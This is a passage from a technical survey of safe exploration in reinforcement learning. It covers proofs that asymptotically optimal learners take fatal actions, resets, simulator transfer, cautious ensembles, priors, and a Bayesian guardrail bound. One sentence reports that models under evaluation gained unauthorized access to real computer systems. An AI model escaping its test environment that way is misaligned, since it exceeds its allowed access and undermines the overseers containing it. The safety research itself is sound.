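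Suppose instead that, with positive probability, the learner carries out the recipe exactly n times and then never again. We can construct a second environment that is identical to the true one until the learner completes the recipe for the (n + 1)th time, and then gives the maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, since a program for it needs only the true environment, the recipe and a counter. It therefore belongs to the class, so the learner must be asymptotically optimal there too.

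For a one-step recipe (m = 1), the learner could reach heaven in the second environment at each later visit to the panel, so the best achievable value there is 1. The learner never does this, so it observes the same things as in the true environment, and by the No Heaven Assumption its value stays bounded away from 1. This gap between its value and the best achievable value recurs at each visit, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The learner must therefore pull the lever again, and the same reasoning applies to every n.

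The argument extends to longer recipes by induction. If the learner holds the lever for m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from completing an m-step recipe. In the second environment, that last step would lead to heaven, so the learner cannot avoid taking it forever.

If the event stays accessible, repeated attempts cause it with probability 1. Each attempt causes it with probability at least ε, so the probability that it has not happened after j separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ʲ. This bound tends to zero as j grows. If ε is 1%, it is about 0.7% after 500 attempts.

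The conclusion holds even if the learner considers the second environment unlikely. That environment could be absurd, such as a world in which pulling the lever does nothing 10,000 times and then brings eternal bliss. A guarantee of optimality in every environment of the class covers the absurd ones too, and no finite number of failures rules them all out. The same conclusion also holds for classes without absurd environments, such as the two simple MDPs in the button example.

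### How fast to explore

It might seem that a learner could escape by exploring more and more rarely. Suppose that at each step t from 2 on, it takes a fatal action with probability 1/t, independently of earlier steps. Its probability of surviving to step N is

(1/2)·(2/3)·(3/4)·…·((N − 1)/N) = 1/N,

since every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. Survival tends to zero even though exploration becomes extremely rare.

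If the probability is 1/t² instead, each factor is (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and the product is (N + 1)/(2N), which tends to 1/2. The learner now has an even chance of surviving forever. But if the action is harmless, the learner takes it an average of only 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64, times over an infinite run. With probability 1/2 it never takes the action, so it would miss the jackpot half the time.

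| Chance of taking the action at step t | Survival to step 1,000 if it is fatal | Survival forever if it is fatal | Tries it infinitely often if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0 | yes |
| 1/t | 0.1% | 0 | yes |
| 1/t² | 50.05% | 50% | no |

No intermediate rate avoids the dilemma. If attempts are independent and each has a probability below 1, the probability of survival has a positive limit if and only if the attempt probabilities have a finite sum. The attempts eventually stop under exactly the same condition.

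### Learners that meet the demand

The theorem would be vacuous if no learner could be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic learner can meet the strong version of this standard, under any computable discounting scheme. Such a learner can't repeatedly explore for long stretches and stay optimal, but some environments reward exploration only after a long stretch. A randomized learner avoids this problem because it can let its exploration probability fall to zero and still explore infinitely often.

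Cohen and colleagues used this to construct Inq ("inquisitive reinforcement learner"), which is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. Exploring single actions with probability 1/t would not be enough, because two independent exploratory steps in a row would have a probability of only about 1/t², so such pairs would eventually stop occurring. Inq considers expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those that are expected to yield more information. Its total exploration probability still tends to zero.

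Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already questioned whether asymptotic optimality is desirable. BayesExp, a weakly asymptotically optimal learner, has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A learner can also achieve weak asymptotic optimality by entering a trap, where the best policy may be simple and the reward very low.

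Cohen and Hutter ran three asymptotically optimal methods, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, in a grid of 100 cells. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a learner that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The learners initially believed that an unknown cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap. They explored until they fell into traps. The experiment illustrates the theorem but is a weak test of it, because the programs were approximations that planned only six steps ahead and traps were very common.

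Researchers still base asymptotic guarantees on this kind of exploration. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes adding random actions at a fixed rate to a learner called Self-AIXI, so that its performance provably comes within a margin of the optimum. The theorem does not directly cover this weaker guarantee, but the fixed rate is enough to show the danger. Every finite sequence of actions always has at least some fixed positive probability of occurring next, so a learner that keeps meeting a fatal opportunity eventually takes it.

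### Can a learner simply stop exploring?

AIXI begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all computable environments, and chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward under that prior. Hutter had conjectured that this made AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some cases.

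Cohen and Hutter give a simplified example. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. The probability that i = 0, so that action 1 pays from the start, is 1/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start and keeping to it if it pays is worth

0.25·1 + 0.75·0.9·0.5 = 0.5875,

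which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. Now suppose the learner tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the step never comes rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The learner therefore gives up for good, even though action 1 might start paying at step 101. Cohen and Hutter call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

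When Cohen presented the paper on LessWrong, in *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why it did not recommend Bayesian optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian learner explores depends on its prior, and almost every policy is optimal under some prior, so little can be said in general about its exploration. A Bayesian learner balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it is not guaranteed to get the balance right.

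A construction by Leike and Hutter supports Cohen's reply. They start with any computable policy and build a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. As long as the learner follows the policy, this environment produces the same observations as the learner's ordinary beliefs predict, so the learner never sees evidence against it. The learner then keeps to the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls close to zero. In a bit-prediction task, it could keep getting only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. The policy could also be dangerous, so AIXI is not safe in general even though the theorem does not apply to it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also note that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

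### How people explore

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that people do not explore at random, since they try new foods and meet new people with a good idea of what to expect. The commenter added that the theorem requires a learner to perform well even in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which people know won't happen. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the real world exists and that someone could follow it, but corrected "know" to "pretty sure". Under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, he argued, we must either forgo some knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, or destroy ourselves. Slowing down science in certain areas would be one way to choose safety.

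The problem remains even if the learner rules out universes with changing laws of physics, since the button example needs only two plausible environments. People stay alive partly because they don't insist on becoming optimal in every environment they consider possible. One of the paper's two authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

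A commenter named Rohin defended a more modest kind of exploration, in which a learner with a good model can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but is quite sure that they won't poison him. This is compatible with the theorem because such a learner never tries some actions, and so gives up the guarantee of optimality. It is close to taking only common safe actions, except that being "quite sure" leaves some risk.

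It is less clear what weaker guarantee could replace asymptotic optimality. One participant suggested comparing the learner with the best of a limited set of strategies, but could not find a satisfactory set. Cohen thought there was no really good answer and offered only the paper's alternative, a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

Small children are a harder case for the claim that people explore safely, because they start without a good model. As another commenter pointed out, toddlers left to themselves would investigate electrical sockets, moving vehicles and poisonous plants. Cohen and Hutter describe parenting as an attempt to keep a child's surroundings nearly communicating: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Within those limits, the child can recover from her mistakes until she knows enough to judge which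 unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

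## Learning where mistakes can be undone

Engineers can also design the environment so that mistakes can be undone, usually by adding a reset that lets the learner leave any trap. For example, a game restarts, a simulator reloads its initial state, or a technician picks up a fallen robot. This is the most common way around the impossibility results.

With a reset, a learner needs to fail at most once in either M1 or M2. It takes action a, and if that leads to the trap, it resets and takes b from then on. In the example with ten two-way choices in a row, every learner without resets had a survival probability of at most 1/1,024 in some environment. With resets, each failure reveals the safe action at one of the choices, so the learner fails at most ten times and needs at most 65 actions to get through.

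A learner can also manage without a reset if it can survive enough failures. Suppose that, in the same example, each wrong action does one unit of damage and the fourth unit destroys the learner. After a wrong action that it survives, the learner takes the other action and moves on. Whatever rule it follows, its first try at each choice is right half the time on average over the 1,024 environments. Its average probability of getting through is therefore 176/1,024, or about 17%, and in at least one environment its chance is no better than that. If it could survive ten units, it would always get through.

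The learner still enters unsafe states in these examples, so it doesn't meet the strict requirement of never entering them. The reset only keeps the harm from failure small, and to do that it must restore everything that matters. If a robot falls on someone, standing it back up doesn't undo the injury. The method also assumes that failures stay inside the training environment, which isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) both report that models under evaluation gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

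### How much damage a learner must accept

When failure is tolerable, a learner can find every unsafe action while suffering a finite amount of damage on average. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* for a learner that receives a signal after every action, 1 for damage and 0 for none.

Their simplest setting has no states, only K actions, each of which does damage with its own fixed, unknown probability. An action is unsafe if this probability is above zero. The learner keeps trying actions and permanently drops any that does damage. It never drops a safe action, and each unsafe action does damage exactly once. The learner needs 1/μ tries on average to detect an action that does damage with probability μ, which is two tries if μ is 0.5 and 1,000 if μ is 0.001. Castellano and colleagues count every try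 of an unsafe action as "exposure", whether or not it does damage.

Suppose that M of the K actions are unsafe, each with a damage probability of at least μ, and that the learner picks at random among the actions it has not dropped. The expected number of tries until it has found all the unsafe ones is at most

[M + (K − M)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)]/μ.

(The published theorem replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M with log(M + 1), which is large enough for base-2 logarithms but not for natural ones.) With 100 actions, ten of which are unsafe and each do damage with probability 1%, the bound is about 27,400 tries. On average, about 1,000 of these tries involve unsafe actions, and ten do damage.

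In an MDP, the damage may come later than the mistake. For example, a door may be harmless but lead to a room where every action does damage. Castellano and colleagues' algorithm keeps a table with an entry for each state-action pair. It repeatedly draws a pair that it has not yet marked as unsafe and samples what happens. It marks the pair if damage occurs, or if the action leads to a state where every action is already marked, so marks spread backwards from the damage to the decisions that make it possible. In the example, the algorithm first marks the actions in the room, then marks the door the next time it samples going through it.

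The expected number of samples until the table is complete is at most

(L + 1)·(S·A/ρ)·log(S·A + 1),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ρ a lower bound on every transition probability that isn't zero. L is the lag, the longest that the learner may have to wait to see the damage that an unsafe action can cause. With 100 states, four actions, ρ = 0.01 and a lag of three steps, the bound is about 960,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues describe it as loose. They also argue that finding the unsafe actions takes far fewer samples than finding a nearly optimal policy, because the learner only has to detect damage and doesn't have to estimate how good each action is.

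This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the learner can survive damage and can sample any action in any state as often as it likes. It can do neither in M1 and M2. Such sampling requires more than a reset to the start, and a simulator allows it but a physical robot generally doesn't. Castellano and colleagues accept that "unsafe events during training are unavoidable" for a learner without a model.

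In their simulated robot experiment, a robot moved at constant speed in a square with an obstacle in the middle, and hitting the obstacle or an outer wall counted as damage. The learner filled in its table over two million episodes, each of which lasted until a collision or for 100 steps. It then learned to navigate to a goal using only actions it had not marked. In samples of 100 trajectories taken at several stages of this training, it always reached the goal safely. A standard learner reached the goal in 49 of 100 trajectories, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison shows the value of knowing what to avoid, but it does not count the two million episodes the first learner took to learn this.

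Some designers can tolerate a little damage when the policy is in use as well. If a policy may suffer up to a fixed number of units of damage in a run, the algorithm can include the remaining damage budget in the state. The policy must then never let that budget fall below zero, and the same method works with a larger table.

Unsafe actions are harder to detect when some rate of damage is tolerated, because one damaging try no longer proves that an action is unsafe. For problems with actions but no states, Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that drops an action once its record of damage fits the maximum tolerated rate much better than a clearly lower rate. Suppose the maximum is 10%, the lower rate is 5%, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of dropping an action whose true rate is 5%. Detecting an action just above the maximum then takes roughly 150 tries, about 15 of which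 do damage. The designer can shorten the test by accepting a greater chance of dropping good actions.

### Rare transitions

The bound for MDPs contains ρ, the smallest nonzero transition probability. The algorithm doesn't need ρ to complete the table in finite time on average, but without ρ there is no way to tell when the table is complete. An unmarked pair may be safe, or its danger may be too rare to have appeared yet.

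Suppose an action leads to a trap with probability 0.001. The probability that n trials all avoid the trap is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. After 2,995 trials without reaching the trap, a tester can therefore exclude a transition this likely at 95% confidence. If the probability were 0.000001, the tester would need about three million such trials. No number of trials can exclude every hidden transition, because a sufficiently rare one would probably not have appeared.

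Long runs require more trials. For the total risk over 1,000 steps to stay below 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.00001 or less, and ruling out a higher risk takes about 300,000 clean trials. Large environments also require more trials. A tester can be 95% confident that none of 400 state-action pairs does damage with a probability of 0.001 or more after about 9,000 clean trials of each pair, or 3.6 million in total.

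Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove an impossibility theorem based on the same difficulty. They fix a policy and ask whether samples can establish that it reaches a target with probability 1. The hidden transition in their example therefore helps the policy reach the target, but a hidden transition into a trap causes the same problem.

The example has three states, which we can call the start, the waiting room and the target. In its simplest form, the policy always moves from the start to the waiting room. It then stays there with probability 1 − ε at each step and moves to the target with probability ε. If ε is positive, however small, the policy reaches the target with probability 1. If ε is zero, it never does. The learner may reset the simulator whenever it likes, but until it sees the rare transition, its observations fit both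 cases. To see the transition with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

log δ / log(1 − ε)

samples from the waiting room. This number grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

The theorem is about certificates, which prove that a policy is correct. A certificate here assigns a non-negative number to each state. Outside the target, this number must fall on average by at least some fixed positive amount at every step. Since the number cannot fall below zero, a certificate guarantees that the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. In a finite MDP, every policy that does this has a certificate. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can reliably produce a correct certificate, or check a proposed one, if the number of samples it uses depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence.

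The three-state example proves the claim about checking. Assigning 2 to the start, 1 to the waiting room and 0 to the target gives a valid certificate for every positive ε but not for ε = 0. With a fixed number of samples and a small enough ε, the samples almost certainly look the same in both cases, so a checker cannot reliably give the right answer in each.

Akshay and colleagues argue that a learner cannot output a correct certificate before it has seen the rare transition. The conclusion holds, but the published proof has a gap. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are correct for every positive ε, so the learner could guess them. A small change to the example closes the gap. Suppose two states lead to the target one after the other through rare transitions, and the learner doesn't know which comes first. A valid certificate must give the earlier state the larger number, so no single guess is right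 for both orders.

Akshay and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the learner knows a lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability. Failing to observe a transition is then evidence that it doesn't exist. If p_min is 0.001, 2,995 trials of an action without a particular transition are enough to rule that transition out at 95% confidence, because its probability would be at least 0.001 if it existed. The bound has to come from outside knowledge of the environment, because any finite set of samples is also compatible with a smaller value.

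The guarantee of finding a certificate also assumes that the policy already reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, so there are no traps on the way. The learner estimates the transition probabilities, calculates the average time to the target from each state in the estimated model, and uses these times as the certificate.

The guarantee can require extremely accurate estimates. Let D be the number of steps on the shortest possible route to the target from the state farthest away. The proof requires a total error in the estimated probabilities below

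(p_min/2)ᴰ/(2D).

With p_min = 0.1, this is about 0.00002 for D = 3 and about 5·10⁻¹⁵ for D = 10. The learner doesn't know D either, and may have to assume its largest possible value, one less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the requirement has to be this strict. In their tests on seven MDPs, the certificate was valid every time, including in three cases where the theory did not guarantee it. However, they added the model errors deliberately, so the tests do not show how many samples a learner would need.

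### From the simulator to the real environment

Samples provide information about the environment that produced them. If a learner trains in a simulator and acts elsewhere, it also needs the simulator to match the environment where it acts. For example, a learner trained in a simulator of M1 may learn to take action a every time without error, then fail at its first step in M2.

Small errors also matter because they accumulate. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most η in total variation. Over T steps, the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by up to about T·η. With η = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, a policy that never fails in the simulator may have a 10% chance of failing in reality. Confirming that the simulator has not left out a dangerous transition with probability 0.0001 would take nearly 30,000 clean trials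 of the action in the real environment, and the simulator was meant to avoid such trials.

Researchers accept this problem because the alternative is to make the mistakes in the real environment. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) notes that a learner must visit unsafe states to learn about safety, and proposes doing this in separate environments. There, the learner trains a "safety critic" to predict whether an action will lead to unsafe behaviour, then uses the critic when it learns new tasks. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), the learner trains in many different practice environments so that its model can also estimate how uncertain its predictions are in a new environment.

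*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for safety to carry over from a controlled environment to the target environment. A policy called the guide first trains in the controlled environment, where it is allowed to fail and receives signals about costs but not about the eventual task. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the target environment. A policy is safe if its expected total cost stays below a limit.

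The controlled environment may leave out details of the target, and so treat several target states as one. The theorem requires that any merged states have the same expected future cost for every action, whatever policy the learner follows. The available actions must also be the same, and the cost limit in training must be at least as strict as in the target. Under these conditions, every policy that is safe in training is safe in the target, because its expected cost is the same in both environments and already meets the training limit.

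Most of the difficulty therefore lies in meeting the condition on merged states. For example, a driving simulator may leave out ice and so treat icy and dry roads as the same state. If late braking has a higher expected cost on ice, the condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may not help with safety if the costs change or if it encounters different situations.

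The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the more successful version of the method, the student acts until it incurs its first cost in an episode, and the guide then takes over for the rest of the episode. This version stayed within the cost limit throughout training in the target environment. The only other method that stayed within the limit had access to a policy already trained on the target task. Learners that started from scratch exceeded the limit early in training, and continuing to train a policy from the controlled environment did not solve the problem. The evaluation did not include the guide's own training. Because the guide takes over only after the first cost, this version works only if that cost is survivable.

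Even an accurate simulator may not cover enough situations. In 2019, the Oxford research group OATML trained agents on a limited set of environments and tested them, with no further learning, on new ones drawn from the same distribution. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously in the new environments.

The group tried to reduce these failures in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. It averaged the estimates of nine networks and added a classifier that blocked actions it predicted to be catastrophic. Both changes reduced the failures, even with few training environments, without lowering the share of grids the agent solved. In CoinRun, a harder game with jumps, averaging over five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent cannot change course in the air. The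 researchers suspected that averaging made the agent's actions inconsistent from one step to the next. Disagreement among the agents still helped predict a catastrophe shortly before it happened, especially when they had trained on only a few levels, so the system could use it to decide when to request human intervention.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

If training cannot cover everything, a learner might still behave cautiously when it meets something new. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learner can develop this caution without being told which situations or actions are safe. The learner trains with rewards, then acts in new situations without receiving further rewards or changing its behaviour.

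In the simplest test, the learner is shown a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten correspond to the digits and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh represents asking for help and always gives 0.25. After training, the learner is shown pictures of clothing or letters instead. A person would probably ask for help with a picture of a boot, but an ordinary learner that relied on one neural network did so less than 2% of the time. It extrapolated from the digits, and only one of its ten reward estimates had to exceed 0.25 for it to guess a digit.

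The cautious learner uses many networks, trained on the same examples from different random starting points. Their estimates are similar for familiar images but tend to differ for new ones. The algorithm repeatedly draws N of the networks, averages the k lowest estimates of the policy's reward, and adjusts the policy to raise this pessimistic average. In the most cautious setting, it drew 20 networks and used only the lowest estimate.

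| | Asks for help, policy optimised for all new images together | Asks for help, policy optimised for each image separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | at most 6% | 68% |

These figures are for the most cautious setting, except the 6%, which is the highest figure for letters among the cautious policies. Optimising for each image separately has a stronger effect because the algorithm can pick the most pessimistic network for that image. The letters the learner did not ask for help with were usually letters that look like digits, such as "o" or "s". Caution did little harm on familiar images. All the policies labelled at least 96.9% of the test digits correctly, and the most cautious ones asked for help with fewer than 2% of familiar images.

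A harder version has no help action. Answering digit d earns a reward of d + 1 if correct and a penalty of (d + 2)/9 if wrong, so a random guess has the same expected reward for every digit, but wrong answers are penalized more for higher digits. The cautious policies shifted towards lower digits when the input was clothing, although nothing in training had marked those answers as safer.

Asking for help 89% of the time is impressive for a learner that nobody told what caution means, but it is far from a guarantee of safety. If every guess on an unfamiliar image were fatal and the errors were independent, the learner would survive ten such images about 31% of the time. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing. If they all extrapolate in the same wrong way, using their lowest estimate won't make the learner cautious.

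A learner also needs experience to become cautious. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first test with slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the training images. Greater pessimism no longer made the learner ask for help, because its networks had not yet learned that the eleventh action reliably gives a small reward. With 10% of the images, pessimism had an even stronger effect than with the full set.

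They also tested the method in a small driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one increased with speed. In the test, obstacles also appeared on the road. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The other policies almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The cautious policies could do better because some of the networks had generalised from the penalties for collisions beside the road, so their caution depended partly on earlier collisions.

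The method assumes that the learner knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about the rewards. In the paper's opening example, a car encounters snow for the first time. The method could allow for uncertainty about how bad a crash would be, but not about how far the car will slide when it brakes.

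## Starting with a prior over environments

A learner can start with a prior over the possible environments, much as a driver who has never seen snow may have heard that it is slippery. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to the environments that predicted the observations well. A prior lets the learner treat some dangers as unlikely without testing them.

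### What a prior guarantees

Suppose the prior gives M1 a weight of w and M2 the remaining 1 − w, and the learner has to take action a or b. If it takes a with probability p, its failure probability, averaged over the prior, is

w·(1 − p) + (1 − w)·p.

This is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1, and the best possible average is the smaller of w and 1 − w. At w = 0.99, the best average is the 1% calculated earlier for a learner that always takes a and therefore always fails in M2.

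The practical meaning of this 1% depends on what the prior describes. Suppose a company puts the same learner in charge of 1,000 chemical tanks, and each tank independently has a 1% chance of having its valves swapped. About ten tanks will fail. If all the tanks instead share one design and only the design is uncertain, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all will, so the average is still ten.

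A guarantee that the average failure probability is at most ε also guarantees that the failure probability in an environment with prior weight w is at most ε/w, because w times that probability is one of the terms in the average. If ε is 0.1%, the learner fails with probability at most 1% in an environment with a weight of 10%, but it may fail every time in an environment with a weight of 0.1% or less.

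A prior alone does not make a learner cautious. If waiting and falling into the trap both give a reward of 0, a learner that maximises expected reward has no reason to wait, however likely the trap is. If the good state instead gives a total reward of 1 and the trap gives −L, the expected reward of taking a is w − (1 − w)·L. Waiting still gives 0, so the learner prefers to wait only if L is greater than w/(1 − w), which is 99 when w is 0.99. The designer therefore has to specify how bad a failure is or limit its probability directly.

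### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require that a recalled learner can return home with probability at least δ. This probability is an average over the learner's current distribution over MDPs, which they call its belief, and over chance events within each MDP.

They allow beliefs in which what the learner sees in one place tells it about another, and note that safe exploration usually depends on such connections. A rover that can see a slope from a distance can judge it before driving down. (Gaussian process models, which treat nearby states as similar, are another way to build in such connections.)

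Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even with a belief, deciding whether any policy meets the safety requirement is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof starts with the problem of deciding, for a list of clauses with three terms each, whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one term true in every clause. They translate this into a task where the learner must pass every clause to get home. It passes a clause by choosing one of the terms, and succeeds only if that term is true. If the learner considers every assignment equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

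Replacing the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities can make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that is either always open, with probability 0.8, or permanently jammed. In the average MDP, each attempt to pass succeeds with probability 0.8, so a learner that keeps trying gets through with probability 1. Under the original belief, its chance is only 0.8, because trying again doesn't help if the gate is jammed.

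Moldovan and Abbeel correct the average MDP by adding a penalty to each action whose effects are uncertain. For an action in a given state, the penalty is

σ = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − P̄(s′))],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′) is the uncertain probability of reaching s′, P̄(s′) is its average under the belief, and E is the expectation under the belief. They prove that the corrected value never exceeds the true probability of return. For the gate, σ is −0.16 for passing and −0.16 for staying put, or −0.32 per attempt. The average MDP needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the corrected return probability is 1 − 1.25·0.32 = 0.6. This is safely below the true value of 0.8, but it doubles the estimated chance of being stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

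The correction makes planning manageable because each step then involves two problems with efficient standard solutions. The algorithm first updates the belief and finds the policy with the best corrected chance of return from every state. It then looks for a policy that collects as much reward and exploration bonus as possible while keeping the corrected chance of return, averaged over the possible recall times, at least δ. Because these exploration policies often chose actions at random and wandered, the algorithm takes the safest of the actions that the policy proposes, then plans again.

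The guarantee covers a single plan, not the whole run. After every step, the algorithm replans and treats the current state as the new home, so the risks of successive plans can add up.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and get stuck. Its prior came from satellite measurements of the terrain, and it could measure nearby heights more accurately itself. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

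| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average MDP without the correction did equally badly, even when it was required to have a 98% chance of return. Requiring a 100% chance ruled out all exploration, since the satellite data always left some doubt. The experiment shows that safety and exploration need not conflict when the main danger is getting stuck, but it covered only one area and did not test a misleading prior.

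### When a better prior is more dangerous

A learner can also use its belief to estimate how uncertain its risk estimate is. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses this uncertainty to decide which actions a learner may take. For each action in each state, the learner keeps a count for every possible next state. The prior sets the starting counts, and the learner adds 1 to a count each time it observes that transition. The expected probability of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action, and a larger total means greater confidence.

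From these counts, the algorithm calculates the expected risk μ of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that the learner acts as safely as it can after the first action. It also approximates the variance V of this risk. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, then implies that the risk is at most

μ + √(V·C/(1 − C))

with confidence at least C. If the expected risk is 2%, its standard deviation is 3% and C is 0.9, the result is 2% + 3·3% = 11%. The learner may take the action only if this figure is below a chosen limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk, so it may exceed the limit. The required confidence also falls as the learner revisits a state.

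Mitta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with a narrow bridge between unsafe states. The learner could move in four directions or stay put, and it could see two steps ahead. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 96% and otherwise slipped in a random direction. An episode ended when the learner reached the goal, entered an unsafe state or took 400 steps. The table gives averages over ten learners.

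| Prior belief that a move goes as intended | Risk limit | Crossings | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no information) | 33% | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| 20% (no information) | 1% | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| 75% (some information) | 1% | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 96% (accurate) | 1% | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
| 96% (accurate) | 0.33% | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |

With the same 1% limit, the accurate and more confident prior led to almost 30 times as many failures as the vaguer one. The learner with the accurate prior correctly put the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe state at 1%, and often walked right beside one. The learner with the vaguer prior put this chance at 6.25%, so it kept its distance. This overestimate gave it a safety margin that the limit did not provide, because the limit covered only two steps at a time and an episode could contain many such risks. When Mitta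 and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.33%, the accurate prior produced few failures and the most crossings per episode.

The learner with no information failed in 28% of episodes under the stricter limit, compared with 11% under the looser one. Near an unsafe state, every action seemed too risky, so it chose one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and the learner repeated it on every later visit. In one run, it kept choosing to stay put until it slipped.

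The benefit of the vaguer prior was also fragile. When the learner could move diagonally too, the one with the vaguer prior crossed the bridge 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5 times. The one with the accurate prior failed about as often, 15.4 times, but crossed 391.7 times.

All these learners could start again after a failure. The theorem that the estimated risk converges to the true risk also assumes that the learner visits every reachable state and tries every action there infinitely often, which is impossible in an environment with traps. Ordinary Q-learning, which does not estimate risk, failed 990.5 times in 1,500 episodes, so the algorithm greatly reduced the damage from learning but did not eliminate it.

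### A bound on harm under the true hypothesis

Averaging risk across hypotheses can hide a serious danger. If 99 hypotheses imply that an action is harmless and one implies that it is fatal, the average risk may be only 1%, even if that one is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis is true. The cautious response is to act on the highest risk estimate from any hypothesis that is still credible.

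To decide which hypotheses are credible, their method lists them from most to least probable under the posterior. It keeps each hypothesis whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If the true hypothesis has prior weight P and

α < δ·P,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever. Whenever it is in the set, the highest probability of harm among the remaining hypotheses is at least as high as the true one. A guardrail, meaning a check that can block actions, can therefore reject every action whose highest estimate is above a chosen threshold.

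The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability. When the true hypothesis generates the observations, this reciprocal does not increase on average. It starts at 1/P, where P is the hypothesis's prior probability, and grows by a factor of 1/δ if the posterior falls to δ·P. The probability that a non-negative quantity that does not increase on average ever grows by that factor is at most δ. The observations need not be independent, so the result holds for a learner whose actions affect what it sees next.

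The required α depends heavily on the prior. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1% and the designer accepts a 5% chance that it drops out of the credible set, α must be below 0.0005. In the example with M1 at 99% and M2 at 1%, such a small α keeps both environments in the set. The guardrail then blocks action a because it is fatal in M2 and action b because it is fatal in M1, so it allows only waiting, if waiting is possible. With an α of 0.02, M2 drops out, the guardrail allows a, and the learner is certain to fail if M2 is the true environment. With a threshold of zero, the guardrail allows exactly the actions that carry no risk under any credible hypothesis. If the credible set is the whole class, these are the common safe actions.

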